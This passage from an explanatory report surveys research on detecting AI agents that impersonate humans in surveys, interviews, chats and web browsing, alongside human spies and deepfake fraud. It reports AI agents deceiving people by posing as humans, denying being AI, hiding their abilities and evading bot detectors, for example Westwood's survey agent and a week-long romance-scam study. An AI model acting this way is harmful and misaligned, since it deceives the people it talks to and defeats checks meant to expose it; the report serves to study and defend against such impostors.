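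Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent to test whether it could hide its abilities. One part of the program reads the survey page, including sound and still images from any video, and enters answers with simulated mouse movements and typing errors. The other part is a language model, usually OpenAI's o4-mini. It receives a record of its earlier answers and a persona with an age, sex, race, education, income, party and state. It also receives a prompt of about 500 words with instructions to stay in character and imitate human limitations, but no advice on particular questions.

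Westwood repeated each main experiment 300 times with new personas. The 99.8% evasion rate mentioned earlier was the agent's pass rate on attention checks, questions that anyone who reads carefully should get right. The agent made ten mistakes in 6,000 attempts at 20 checks. It also never claimed to have visited the moon or to live in an invented town in Alabama.

In the reversed probes, Westwood asked the agent to do tasks such as solving a calculus problem, writing a program in the old language Fortran, and quoting the US Constitution exactly. It declined 97.7% of the time. It attempted the calculus most often, and the few personas that attempted these tasks mostly had postgraduate degrees. When Westwood asked it to type 17 if it was human and the first five digits of pi if it was a language model, it typed 17 every time. Seven of the nine other models tested also typed 17.

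An unprepared agent would do worse on a reversed probe than these results suggest, because Westwood had refined the prompt using questions designed to expose superhuman ability. The results do show that an operator who knows such questions exist can prepare an agent for them with a few hundred words of general instruction.

The agent was less convincing on geography. It named 75% of state capitals correctly, which Westwood considered unrealistically high for ordinary Americans, though the study had no human comparison group. Its score varied plausibly with the persona's education, from 30% for people who had not finished high school to 95.5% for those with postgraduate degrees. A high score would therefore be weak evidence that any one respondent was an AI. High scores across a whole survey might show that something was wrong, but they wouldn't identify the impostors.

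Rothschild and colleagues object that outsiders can't validate the study because Westwood withheld code. According to the manuscript, he released the code that generates the answers and, to prevent misuse, withheld only the scripts that submit them to live surveys. Researchers can therefore check the agent's answers more easily than its claimed ability to submit them undetected.

### Survey tasks that still separate agents from people

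Ordinary attention checks are no longer much use against agents, even ones that run on small models. Panda and colleagues ran agents on a single computer using three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and every model passed the embedded checks in all 200 of its runs. The survey page made this easier because the agents could read in its code what kind of answer each field accepted.

These checks can still catch careless people. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, 67% of respondents suspected of using AI passed a reading comprehension question, compared with 91% of the others. The leading chatbots answered the same question correctly when the researchers tested them. The most likely explanation is that the suspects used a chatbot only for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions without reading them.

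Questions with no right answer worked better. When asked whom they would invite to dinner, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with only one of the other 153 people. The others were more likely to choose a relative, a friend or a performer such as Taylor Swift. When asked the shape of a red ball, 80% of the suspected AI users wrote something like "sphere", while 69% of the others wrote "round" or "circle".

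Naming a scientist at dinner has a likelihood ratio of about 53 in these figures, but only one of the 153 named one. If three had, the ratio would have been about 18. The question also missed two-thirds of the suspects. The suspects were people who had apparently pasted text from a chatbot or admitted to using one, so the result may not apply to an agent instructed to answer like a retired bus driver.

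Commercial browser agents were easier to catch because many disclosed that they were AI. In February 2026 the same researchers tried Claude, Gemini and Perplexity agents on their survey. Gemini refused in all 90 attempts. The other two completed 63 surveys and reported using AI in 61, although they sometimes named the wrong system. Telling the agents to avoid detection made them less likely to finish. Perplexity completed the basic survey ten times out of ten with a plain request but only twice when told to avoid detection.

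Westwood's agent behaved so differently partly because its prompt gave it a human identity from the start. An honest agent working for an ordinary customer will often say it is an AI if asked directly, so it is worth asking, but a well-prepared AI impostor probably won't.

*Initial Attempts to Detect or Screen Out AI Responses Prove Elusive* (2026), a paper by researchers on body image and eating disorders, reports that ChatGPT agents still differed from people on video tasks, online games, open-ended answers and reCAPTCHA, a common test for bots. However, Westwood's agent could process video and entered data on pages that carried a reCAPTCHA badge. A task that stops a ready-made product may not stop an agent built for the purpose.

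Wang and colleagues found the same with written answers. Existing detectors easily recognised simple AI use but did little better than chance against agents that posed as a complete respondent.

### What an impostor will not say

An impostor may know the right answer and still be unable to give it. In April 2025 Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference that his favourite question for suspected North Korean job applicants was "How fat is Kim Jong Un?" He said they ended the call at once. A North Korean abroad may fear that colleagues or minders will hear an insult to the leader, and being reported for it is much worse than losing one job interview.

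Asking an applicant to mock Kim Jong Un's weight doesn't test knowledge, so studying American culture won't help a North Korean operator pass. The question can still produce false alarms, because a polite candidate may refuse to mock anyone's weight in a job interview. Asking for a criticism of North Korea's government would be fairer. Either question fails if the operator hires an American to do the interview, since that person can freely insult Kim and then hand the work over. An AI agent that took the interview for the operator could also pass, because it has no family in Pyongyang who could be punished for its answer.

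Language models also refuse some things because of their training. Westwood's agent never endorsed two statements on the Need for Chaos scale, a questionnaire about the wish to see society's institutions destroyed. A company could include statements like these and look for respondents who reject them completely. But many peaceful people would reject them too, as Westwood acknowledges, so one refusal is weak evidence that a respondent is an AI.

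Operators can also remove this weakness. Westwood found that a simple change to the prompt corrected the agent's answers, but kept the original prompt for the study. An operator with an open-weight model can even train the refusals out. A North Korean worker's superiors could give him permission to insult Kim if they decided his salary was worth it.

### Why a published question wears out

Meyers described his question in public, so anyone preparing North Korean applicants could read about it the next day. Once a question is published, it catches fewer agents, but genuine people fail it as often as before. Suppose that 5% of those tested are AI agents, and that 90% of agents and 5% of people fail the question. About half of those who fail will be agents. If operators then prepare their agents so that only 10% fail, that share drops to about 10%. A company still relying on the old figures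 would wrongly accuse about nine people for every agent it caught.

A spy service has to brief each officer separately, but an operator can correct every agent that shares a prompt by adding one line to it. A new model may also learn the answer from an article about the question. Models can improve even if nobody is trying to beat the test. On *BrainBench*, OpenAI's models went from 40% with GPT-4o to 71% with GPT-5.4. Westwood expects clever questions that trick particular models to stop working soon. Wang and colleagues found that targeted prompting could remove individual signs of AI use.

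Making the questions harder is a poor solution. Westwood warns that difficult language and logic tasks can exclude less educated people and non-native speakers from the survey, along with the agents.

An examiner can keep a large private stock of questions and use each one only a few times, as an army changes its passwords. Before using a question, the examiner should try it on current AI agents, including one told to hide that it is an AI, and on genuine members of the group. For an American survey, the people tested should include immigrants and people who left school early. The examiner should repeat the agent tests whenever a major new model comes out.

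## Questioning a suspect live

In a live conversation, each answer can suggest the next question, so an interviewer doesn't need a stock of secret ones. If an applicant mentions a colleague who left suddenly, the interviewer can ask who took over the work. A false story may then contradict itself or the known facts, lack details a real memory would supply, or break down on a subject its author never considered. The wartime examiners at Wandsworth could spend days looking for such problems, while an employer may have ten minutes.

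Nearly all the research on interviewing liars has studied humans. Some of the techniques work because lying is hard for people, and those may fail against an AI agent.

### How well people judge lies unaided

In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of 206 reports, in which more than 24,000 people tried to tell lies from truths without special aids. They were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognised 47% of the lies but also mistook 39% of the true statements for lies, which gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. If 5% of applicants were lying, an applicant such a judge disbelieved would have about a 6% chance of lying.

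People whose jobs involve detecting lies did about as well as everyone else. One reason is that liars give few reliable outward signs. In 2003, DePaulo and colleagues reviewed 158 possible signs and found that most had little or no connection with lying. In 2019, Timothy Luke argued that even the more promising signs may look useful only because the studies were small and selectively published.

Most of these experiments gave the judges no facts to compare with the story. Outside the laboratory, such facts seem to matter most for detecting lies. In a 2002 study by Hee Sun Park, Timothy Levine and colleagues, students described how they had discovered a lie. They had usually learned the truth from other people, physical evidence or a confession. Only about 2% had relied solely on how the liar spoke or behaved at the time. Deep-cover spies were also rarely caught because of how they spoke or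 behaved.

### Unexpected questions and withheld evidence

An interviewer can do better by asking about things a liar has not prepared. In a 2009 experiment by Aldert Vrij and colleagues, some pairs of people had lunch together in a restaurant, while others only agreed to say they had. The researchers interviewed each person alone. The liars' answers matched their partners' well on obvious questions, such as what they had done there, but less well on unexpected questions about where things were and the order of events. The researchers also asked everyone to sketch the restaurant, and could correctly classify up to 80% of people by comparing the sketches. That figure comes from the best of several measures, so it probably overstates how well the method works.

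Interviewers can also withhold evidence until the suspect has committed to a story. Suppose the police have found a man's fingerprints on a briefcase. They first ask him to describe his day, then whether he handled any bags, and only then mention the fingerprints. By that point an innocent man will often have mentioned the briefcase, while a guilty man may have denied touching it, leaving it too late to invent a harmless reason for the fingerprints.

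Maria Hartwig, Pär Anders Granhag and colleagues tested this in 2006 with 82 Swedish police trainees, who questioned people about a staged theft. Trainees who had learned the technique judged guilt correctly 85% of the time, compared with 56% for the others. But the trainees had relevant evidence in every case, which real interviewers often lack. An innocent person who has forgotten a detail can also appear to have lied.

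Researchers who have reviewed the wider evidence disagree about how much such techniques help. In 2017 Vrij, Ronald Fisher and Hartmut Blank estimated that methods designed to make lying harder raised accuracy from 56% to 71%. Levine and colleagues disputed that analysis the following year. In 2021 Erik Mac Giolla and Luke looked only at judgements by human observers and found them about 60% accurate, so interviewers who rely on their own impressions should expect a modest gain.

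### The airport trial

Thomas Ormerod and Coral Dando published a much more realistic test in 2015. They sent about 200 volunteers with false cover stories through international airports in Europe, where they made up about one in a thousand passengers. Some security agents watched for suspicious signs such as nervousness. Others had learned to hold a short, friendly conversation and ask about something the passenger claimed to know. For instance, they might ask a supposed student how she got from the railway station to her university.

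The agents who asked questions caught 66% of the volunteers, while those who watched for signs caught fewer than 5%. The questioners also paid attention to when answers became evasive or shorter, so they were not only testing knowledge.

If the questioning also flagged 1% of honest travellers, only about 6% of those flagged would be lying, because so few of the passengers are liars.

The comparison may also be unfair to the agents who watched for signs. The volunteers had little to fear, so they may have seemed calmer than real smugglers. The agents who asked questions had fresh training in a new method, and its inventors ran the trial. Dando and colleagues later reported promising results from similar questioning over text chat after a staged crime by an employee. But no independent team appears to have repeated the airport trial.

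Other evidence supports the poor result for watching passengers. In 2013 the US Government Accountability Office reviewed a programme that trained airport officers to spot suspicious behaviour. The programme had cost about $900 million since 2007. The office found too little evidence that it worked and recommended limiting the programme's funding.

### What still works on a language model

A person who lies has to invent an answer, remember earlier answers and try to look relaxed. Interviewers sometimes make this harder by asking suspects to tell their story backwards. Reversing the order is unlikely to make the task harder for a language model, which can produce an invented story in any order. A model also won't stammer from fear of prison, and a pause before its answer may only be due to a slow connection.

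Missing detail is also an unreliable sign of an AI agent. Galit Nahari, Vrij and Fisher found in 2014 that human liars offered fewer details that an investigator could check, such as a telephone call or a card payment, than truth-tellers did. But a model can easily name a café, its owner and the price of the soup. These details will convince an interviewer who only counts them, though a call to the café may show that it never existed.

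Contradictions can still expose an agent, though for different reasons. In a short conversation, the model usually receives the whole exchange again before each reply, so it has less trouble than a person remembering what it said. But over several days, the agent's software may keep only summaries and lose details. Two agents with the same thin legend may also fill its gaps differently, so an interviewer could ask an applicant and his referee separately to describe their old office, much as Vrij's team asked about the restaurant. An operator can give both agents the same notes, so the interviewer needs to ask about details the notes are unlikely to cover.

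Withholding evidence works partly because guilty people avoid dangerous subjects. An agent that doesn't know about the evidence has no reason to avoid those subjects, but it still has to answer, and an invented answer may conflict with a fact it has never seen. If no website lists which floor a company used in 2023, a more fluent model will be no better at guessing it. It may instead give a vague but plausible reply, such as "I mostly worked from home", which the interviewer will also have to check.

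### Turing tests

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a modern version, circulated in 2025 and published in a journal in 2026. Their judges chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time in a split window, then decided which was the human. A judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) gives the results for five-minute conversations and for a later fifteen-minute test. Some models received a "persona", an instruction to act like an introverted young person who knew internet slang.

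| Conversation | AI system | Judges chose the AI as the human |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| 5 minutes | LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
| 5 minutes | LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% |
| 5 minutes | ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% |
| 15 minutes | GPT-5 with persona | 59% |
| 15 minutes | LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
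| 15 minutes | ELIZA | 17% |

Tripling the time made no difference to LLaMa's result. The two GPT results come from different models, so they don't show whether extra time helped.

Most judges made small talk about daily life and opinions. The most accurate judges said something bizarre or tried to make the model abandon its instructions. Judges also treated typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a person, but an operator can easily ask a model to imitate both. Students did slightly better than people recruited online. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* suggests this was because they could test each other on shared experiences and details of their campus.

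Bergen thought the models could appear human but might need detailed instructions on how to do it. A newer experiment suggests that models now depend less on such instructions. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, asked ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own instructions for passing as human in Finnish, and added only a target length based on the human's answer. They had expected the model to struggle because it had probably learned from much less Finnish than English.

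In May 2026, 36 people completed the Finnish test. Seventeen identified the human, sixteen mistook the AI for the human, and three were undecided. The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but the judges asked only about five questions on average.

The judges did worst when they relied on language. In 23 exchanges they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person, and they were right twice and wrong fifteen times. By contrast, in similar games between people, language has usually been the best way to expose an outsider. Questions about personal memories and tastes helped a little. Questions aimed at the supposed weaknesses of language models worked best, but judges relied on them in only 24 exchanges. Segersven and Henttonen also describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model's answers had the right slang and facts but were unconvincing about fear.

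*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger study, with 72,191 tests and 1,916 human judges. Its six tasks included conversation, captioning images and estimating colours.

### Software as the judge

Software sometimes tells humans from AI better than people do when judging the same conversations. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested automated judges on 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute tests, asking them to choose the human in each pair. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, was right 89% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 78%, GPT-5.5 76%, and the original human judges 55%.

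The persona greatly reduced the language models' accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 96% of the time without it and 59% with it. GPTZero, which looks for statistical patterns in the wording, was hardly affected, but it did poorly on ELIZA, which both language models recognised every time. A company could therefore benefit from using both kinds of judge.

These figures are probably too optimistic for a job interview. An employer usually has only one transcript and can't assume that half of all applicants are AI. On single conversations, GPTZero's accuracy fell to 77%. The best judges were also newer than the AI systems they were judging and may have learned from those systems' output. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports a much worse result from another study, in which seven chatbots acting as judges identified only three AI participants across 98 tests.

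### Schoolchildren in a group chat

In *Detecting AI Impostors*, Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues (2026) studied children who had to find AI agents in a group chat. Each child had an AI double that used the child's personal details and copied their writing style. In a typical game, three children and three agents chatted under code names for 100 seconds, and then the children voted on whom to remove. The children played several rounds on each of two days.

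On the first day, 79.3% of the children's votes correctly identified an agent. The figure rose to 86.7% on the second day, even though by then the children had supplied more personal information and the agents resembled them more closely. The increase was not quite statistically significant.

The children's accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because three of the other five players were agents and a child voting at random would have been right 60% of the time in the first round. Children could also recognise their own double because it claimed to be them. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model that was already old by 2026. Outside a game, people have less reason to suspect that anyone in a chat is an AI.

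The children's change of method is more useful than their score. The share of their messages that used information the agents lacked rose from 3% on the first day to 15% on the second. One child asked what colour the wall was. Another asked how many people were in the chat, and the agent answered six, counting itself and the other two agents.

Everyone in the room could check the colour of the wall, but in Finland the judges and the other players took part remotely, and judgements based on physical surroundings were no better than guessing. There were only 14 such judgements, but the difference makes sense because a model can make up a plausible view from a window if the person asking can't see it.

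### A week of friendly messages

In the romance-scam study mentioned earlier, *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) told 22 participants that they would exchange messages with two people for a week. One partner was an AI agent, but participants had no reason to suspect that AI was involved. Both partners followed a plan based on real scammers' manuals, and on the seventh day each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

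The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for most of its conversation. Other software added typing errors, split long replies into several messages and waited before sending them. This software also kept a summary of each day and started new conversations after long silences.

Ten participants (46%) installed the app the agent recommended, and four (18%) installed the one the human partner recommended. The apps were different, which may explain some of the gap. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, not experienced criminals. Still, participants reported trusting the agent more and sent it at least 70% of their messages.

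Some participants briefly suspected the agent, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided it was human. One asked the agent whether it was using AI to write its answers, and believed its explanation that it was typing between work projects. When the agent forgot someone's name or introduced itself twice, it apologised for being forgetful. People forget names too, so accepting the excuse was reasonable.

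Asking directly was no more useful. The researchers gave the agent's instructions to three commercial models and asked each model in five different ways whether it was an AI, repeating each question twenty times. None of the 300 attempts produced an admission.

At the end, the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mainly to hindsight, since people reinterpret oddities once they know there was something to find. Choosing between two partners is also much easier than judging whether one stranger is human. But the participants could hardly have done so well by guessing. The conversations must have contained useful clues, but the participants had no reason to compare their two partners until the reveal.

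The agent's warmth may have made suspicion less likely. 김 (2026), in *SNS AI 봇, 친근할수록 더 못 알아본다”…탐지율 38% 불과*, reports a simulation in which 1,722 participants spotted 38% of friendly, reasonable bots in social media comments and 50.2% of hostile ones. Surfshark, which sells security software, ran the simulation.

### Faces and voices on a call

Software can replace a caller's face or copy a voice as they speak, so a video call is not as much safer than text as it seems. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 people from inside scam operations about their use of AI. At least three-quarters described the use of synthetic faces or voices, including in brief video calls meant to reassure the victim. In April 2025, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that a colleague with no experience of the technology had taken 70 minutes to make a false face suitable for a live job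 interview.

People are not good at recognising these fakes. Alexander Diel and colleagues combined 56 papers in 2024 and found an average accuracy of about 57% for video and 62% for audio, neither reliably better than guessing. Most of this research used recordings, however, so participants couldn't ask questions. Automated detectors often score well on the fakes used to develop them, but Nuria Chandra and colleagues found in 2025 that open-source detectors did much worse on fakes that circulated online in 2024.

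Synthetic voices in conversation were easier to detect, at least until recently. In *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 397 people listened to dialogues of 20 to 60 seconds and judged whether one speaker was a machine. They mistook the nine conversational voice systems for humans 7% to 31% of the time. They recognised real people as human 87% of the time in English but only 70% in Chinese, so relying on listeners' judgement would wrongly flag many real people speaking Chinese.

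The voice systems understood the conversation well but had flat rhythm and few natural hesitations. The researchers collected these judgements by September 2025, and newer systems probably sound better. The listeners also could not ask their own questions.

An interviewer can make a false face or voice harder to maintain by asking the caller to do something unexpected. Govind Mittal and colleagues tested eight such challenges for video, including turning the head and covering part of the face, which visibly damaged the fakes. Human viewers scored 88.6% and software 80.1% on a scale where guessing gives 50%. In related work on voice cloning, challenges such as whispering helped software much more than human listeners, who were right 73% of the time. Like published questions, these challenges may become less effective as operators train newer systems on them.

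A challenge based on shared knowledge may stay effective for longer. In July 2024 a Ferrari executive received a call from someone who sounded like the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. The impostor had copied Vigna's voice from public recordings, which didn't include that private conversation.

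Earlier that year, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering company Arup had sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video meeting with fake colleagues. Police thought the fraudsters had prepared the videos in advance. If so, almost any question that needed a specific answer could have exposed them.

### A ten-minute interview

Suppose a man applies for a remote job and says he worked for three years as a data engineer at a parcel company in Columbus, Ohio. With his permission, the interviewer calls the company on its public number and speaks to his former manager, who tells her that his team moved from the fourth floor to a warehouse across the road in 2023, and that a duplicated barcode caused its worst system failure that winter. She can't find either fact online, and she doesn't mention them to the applicant before the interview.

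| Minutes | Question or task | What the interviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | "Describe an ordinary week in that job." | People and routines the manager should recognise |
| 2–4 | "Where did your team sit, and did that ever change?" | The move to the warehouse |
| 4–6 | "What was the worst failure that winter, and how did you find the cause?" | The duplicated barcode |
| 6–8 | "Please share your screen and change one part of the code you sent us." | Whether he understands his own work |
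| 8–10 | "Your manager remembers this differently. Can you help me understand why?" | Any explanation he offers |

The first question gets him to commit to an account before he knows what the interviewer has learned. If he says someone called Marta trained him, the interviewer can ask the manager about Marta afterwards. The coding task is weaker evidence because an agent could do it well, but it may expose a front person who has never seen the code. The interviewer can also ask him to turn his head while he talks. She should ask every applicant to do this, so that nobody is singled out for their accent or appearance.

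The last question protects genuine applicants, who may have worked from home, joined after the move or forgotten which floor they used. The interviewer should check a reasonable explanation before treating the mismatch as a lie.

Suppose she has three such facts and treats two or more wrong answers as a reason to investigate. If impostors get each one wrong 60% of the time and genuine applicants 10% of the time, and the errors are independent, she will flag about 65% of impostors and 3% of genuine applicants. If 2% of applicants are impostors, about a third of those she flags will be impostors. These error rates are invented, so an employer would need to measure real ones.

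The interview will not stop a front person who really held the job he describes, because he is telling the truth about his past. The employer can discover the arrangement only after someone else starts doing his work.

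## Watching behaviour over time

An employer who has hired a front person may still notice that somebody else is doing the work. Colleagues can watch a new recruit for months, and a website can record every click. But the signs are usually small, and most have an innocent explanation. People who worked beside Russian illegals in Brazil saw several such signs and gave them little weight.

### Shmyrev's cameras and Utekhin's gemstones

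Artem Shmyrev ran a 3D printing company in Rio as Gerhard Daniel Campos Wittich. According to the New York Times investigation in the NZ Herald, his friends and staff remembered that he disconnected his computer from the internet whenever he was not using it, and sometimes sent his employees home so that he could work alone. He took sudden trips to Europe and Asia, and seemed to have more money than the business could earn. He hated cameras, and panicked when a local newspaper printed a photograph of him near Rio's mayor at the opening of a technology centre, and one former employee recalled joking that the Federal Police might be looking for him.

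Aleksandr Utekhin's cover as a jeweller called Eric Lopes was much weaker. In 2021 he paid for a spot on a television programme about successful entrepreneurs, then refused to appear on camera. The employee who took his place knew so little about the business that Utekhin had to keep telling her what to say. The presenter said she had wondered whether something was going on. When police reached his shops, they found none of the gold and gemstones he had advertised on Instagram. Investigators believe the firm existed only to support his false identity.

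Shmyrev's friends said his oddities seemed significant only in hindsight. To decide whether they should have worried sooner, we would need to know how many honest business owners also dislike cameras or share his other habits. There are no figures on that, and reporters who interview the friends of exposed spies don't interview the friends of ordinary business owners for comparison.

Suppose Rio has 100,000 small-business owners, one of whom is a spy. Suppose also that 5% of the others avoid cameras, 5% keep their computers offline and 5% have unexplained money. If these traits were unrelated, only about a dozen of the others would have all three, and the police could investigate every one of them. But someone who hides income from the tax office has a reason for all three. If 0.5% of owners hide income, the police would have to pick out the spy from among 500 tax cheats.

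Utekhin's jewellery firm was easier to test, because a jeweller should have stock to show. The police found his shops empty, but he had already left, so this doesn't prove that he never had any gemstones. A customer who had asked to see them while he was still in business might have learned a lot in an afternoon about whether the firm was real. The same test would not have exposed Shmyrev, whose company had real clients, including a television network and the Brazilian military.

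### What a website can record

A web page can record, to the millisecond, when a visitor moves the pointer, presses a key or scrolls. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) used such a page to compare people with seven AI agents. Five were commercial products: ChatGPT Agent and Atlas from OpenAI, Claude for Chrome from Anthropic, Comet from Perplexity, and Manus from Meta. The other two, Browser Use and Skyvern, were open-source.

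The clearest difference between people and agents was in how the mouse moved. A person moves the pointer across the screen along a slightly curved path, and the browser reports many positions on the way. An agent's software already has the button's coordinates and sends the browser a command to click there. All seven agents produced a single movement, at the target, followed immediately by the click.

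The agents also typed differently from people. People hold each key for roughly a tenth of a second, pause irregularly, and often press the next key before releasing the last one. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted whole answers into text boxes, and Claude normally filled the boxes without pressing any keys. Browser Use, Skyvern and Manus pressed keys, but with an average of only 1 to 10 milliseconds between them. Skyvern also tended to type an answer, delete it all, and type a similar one.

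ChatGPT Agent made a mistake like Karl Meier's early glass of cider. It sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac, but it pasted text with Ctrl+V, the Windows and Linux shortcut, instead of the Mac's Command+V.

The browser also has a fingerprint, made up of the details it sends each website about the screen, fonts, time zone and processor so that pages display properly. ChatGPT Agent runs on its maker's computers, and it always reported 13 processor cores and a single font, Calibri. An agent that runs on its user's own computer is harder to recognise this way. Atlas, Browser Use and Claude had identical fingerprints on the same Mac, and their user's ordinary browsing could have the same one.

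The connection has further traits. Its internet address may belong to a home or a data centre, and its opening message lists the encryption methods that the visitor's software supports. Different programs send different lists.

An account's hours of activity take longer to collect. People have to sleep, so an account that posts for two weeks without a gap of more than three hours is probably automated or shared. Normal hours are much weaker evidence that an account is human, since an agent that works only when its user gives it a task will keep its user's hours. Activity at times that don't fit an account's claimed home can also be suspicious, but night-shift workers and travellers keep such hours too. The recent studies of browser agents provide little evidence about activity hours because they recorded short visits. In *FP-Agent*, for example, most agents finished a task within three minutes.

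### Seven agents and 56 students

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria gave seven AI agents and 56 undergraduates three tasks: booking a flight, shopping, and replying in a discussion forum. Each agent completed 1,000 sessions. The undergraduates used their own computers and supplied 546 sessions in total. The researchers trained a program on 80% of the sessions, then used it to label the rest as human or as one of the seven agents.

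The researchers measured the program's performance with an F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and falls when the program misses sessions of a given type or applies a label wrongly. The program scored 0.82 using browser traits, 0.999 using 50 measurements of behaviour, and 1 using both. The combined version needed only about a minute of activity to get close to its best performance.

A fifth of the human sessions is about 110, so a perfect result means no false alarms in roughly 110 sessions. The actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.7%. That limit could be higher for the general public, since the sessions came from a few dozen students who each repeated the tasks.

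The program had also seen every agent perform every task during training. When the researchers left one task out of training and tested the program on it, the score for behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser traits raised it back to between 0.93 and 0.97. Some errors may have come from mistaking one agent for another, which wouldn't matter to a website operator who only wants to know whether a visitor is human.

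The study did not test the program on an agent that was absent from its training data. The program has only eight possible answers, so it would have to label a new agent either as human or as one of the seven agents it was trained to recognize.

### Detectors that expected ordinary bots

Choudhary and colleagues trained four detectors to separate humans from old-fashioned bots, then tested them on an unfamiliar agent, using sessions in which Claude operated a browser. Three of the four misclassified between 30% and 39% of those sessions as human. The fourth caught every session, but apparently by luck, because it had learned to treat missing scroll and mouse data as signs of a bot.

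Detectors trained with agents as a third category caught every agent. The researchers then tried 9,401 combinations of up to five measurements to see how few they needed. One pair, how often the mouse moved and how much click duration varied, was enough to find every agent session in the test without flagging a human. The test included about 150 human sessions, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 2%.

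The detectors in the study by Choudhary and colleagues recognised the software that carried out the model's decisions, which doesn't produce the stream of small movements that comes from a physical mouse. An ordinary script that used the same software might leave similar traces with no AI involved. The researchers had expected the model's thinking to reveal the agent, because an agent stops while the model plans and then carries out several actions in a burst, but the detectors worked without measuring those pauses.

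The study covered only one model and one way of controlling a browser. Its human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, while the agent did ten other kinds of task. This difference in tasks could have made the two groups look more different than they were. But the result held when the researchers removed measurements that depended on the task, such as typing speed, so the tasks are probably not the main explanation.

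### Six agents that visited protected websites

A bot can get past a website's defences and still not look human. For *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues set up websites to attract and record bots, and protected nine of them in different ways. Some only had a notice asking bots to stay away. Others used CAPTCHAs, made the visitor's computer solve a calculation, or relied on products from Cloudflare. Two sites combined several defences. The researchers sent six AI agents and some older kinds of bot to the sites, and asked the agents to fill in a short form.

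Two agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past every defence when they ran on the Claude Sonnet 4.5 model. Yet the records of 1,383 visits were enough to distinguish all six agents from people. A program trained on most of the visits correctly identified the source of 99.3% of the rest when it combined connection and browser traits. It identified 93.1% using browser traits alone, 60% using internet addresses alone and 45% using encryption lists alone.

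In a similar comparison in *FP-Agent*, Cloudflare's free controls fully blocked only Manus, probably because it identifies itself. The other six agents completed their tasks even though their behaviour was easy to recognise.

Some of the agents that Fayolle and colleagues tested had a "stealth" setting meant to make them harder to detect, but it often made them easier to detect. Google's reCAPTCHA let Crawl4AI and the online version of Browser Use through in their normal settings but blocked both in stealth mode. Crawl4AI's stealth mode changed what the browser reported about itself, and some of the new details were inconsistent with each other. Browser Use's stealth traffic came from data-centre addresses with a bad reputation, while its normal traffic mostly came through home connections.

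Shmyrev had a similar problem with cameras. A photograph of a businessman at an opening was hardly worth remembering, but people remembered his panic.

The finding applies only to the stealth settings the researchers tried. Other methods of concealment might still work, and a website that doesn't detect a well-hidden agent will count it as a person. The human comparison was also very limited, because the researchers made all the human visits themselves, from two Linux laptops. They ran the local agents on the same laptops, though, so the program could not have told those agents from people just by recognising the computer.

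### Recognising the computer instead of the agent

A detector that appears to recognise agents may only have learned to recognise their computers. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) checked for this using the records from *FP-Agent*, in which the seven agents had run on only seven devices. In an ordinary test, a detector given browser and connection traits rated a randomly chosen agent as more suspicious than a randomly chosen person 98% of the time. That fell to 62% when the test used devices the detector had not seen before. Guessing would give 50%.

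Checks for contradictions, such as a browser that reports two different operating systems, held up better on new devices, scoring 0.77. This makes sense because a contradiction is suspicious on any computer, while an unusual number of processor cores may only mean that the computer is new to the detector.

Nilforushan and colleagues also built a research agent that existing detectors classified as human. Their own detector, which combines behavioural and browser checks, wrongly flagged 2.58% of the people in one test and between 3.2% and 7.9% in another, where the people's devices were new to the detector.

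| Study | Agents | People | Result on familiar agents | Result on unfamiliar agents or devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FP-Agent* | 7 | 56 students | No errors with behaviour and browser traits combined | Not tested |
| Choudhary and colleagues | 1 | People solving CAPTCHAs | Two measurements found every agent session | Three of four human-or-bot detectors missed 30–39% |
| Fayolle and colleagues | 6 | The researchers | 99.3% of visits identified | Not tested |
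| Nilforushan and colleagues | The 7 from *FP-Agent* | The students from *FP-Agent* | 0.98, where guessing gives 0.5 | 0.62 on new devices |

Suppose a website has 10,000 visitors, 100 of whom are agents, and its detector catches every agent. With a false-alarm rate of 2.58%, it would also flag about 255 people, so 28% of the flagged visitors would be agents. With a rate of 7.9%, it would flag about 780 people, and only 11% would be agents.

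Even a correct result shows only that software operated the browser, and the software may be an honest customer's agent. A front person who reads a chatbot's answers on one screen and types them on another would probably pass, because a human is doing the typing.

### A contractor's slow keystrokes

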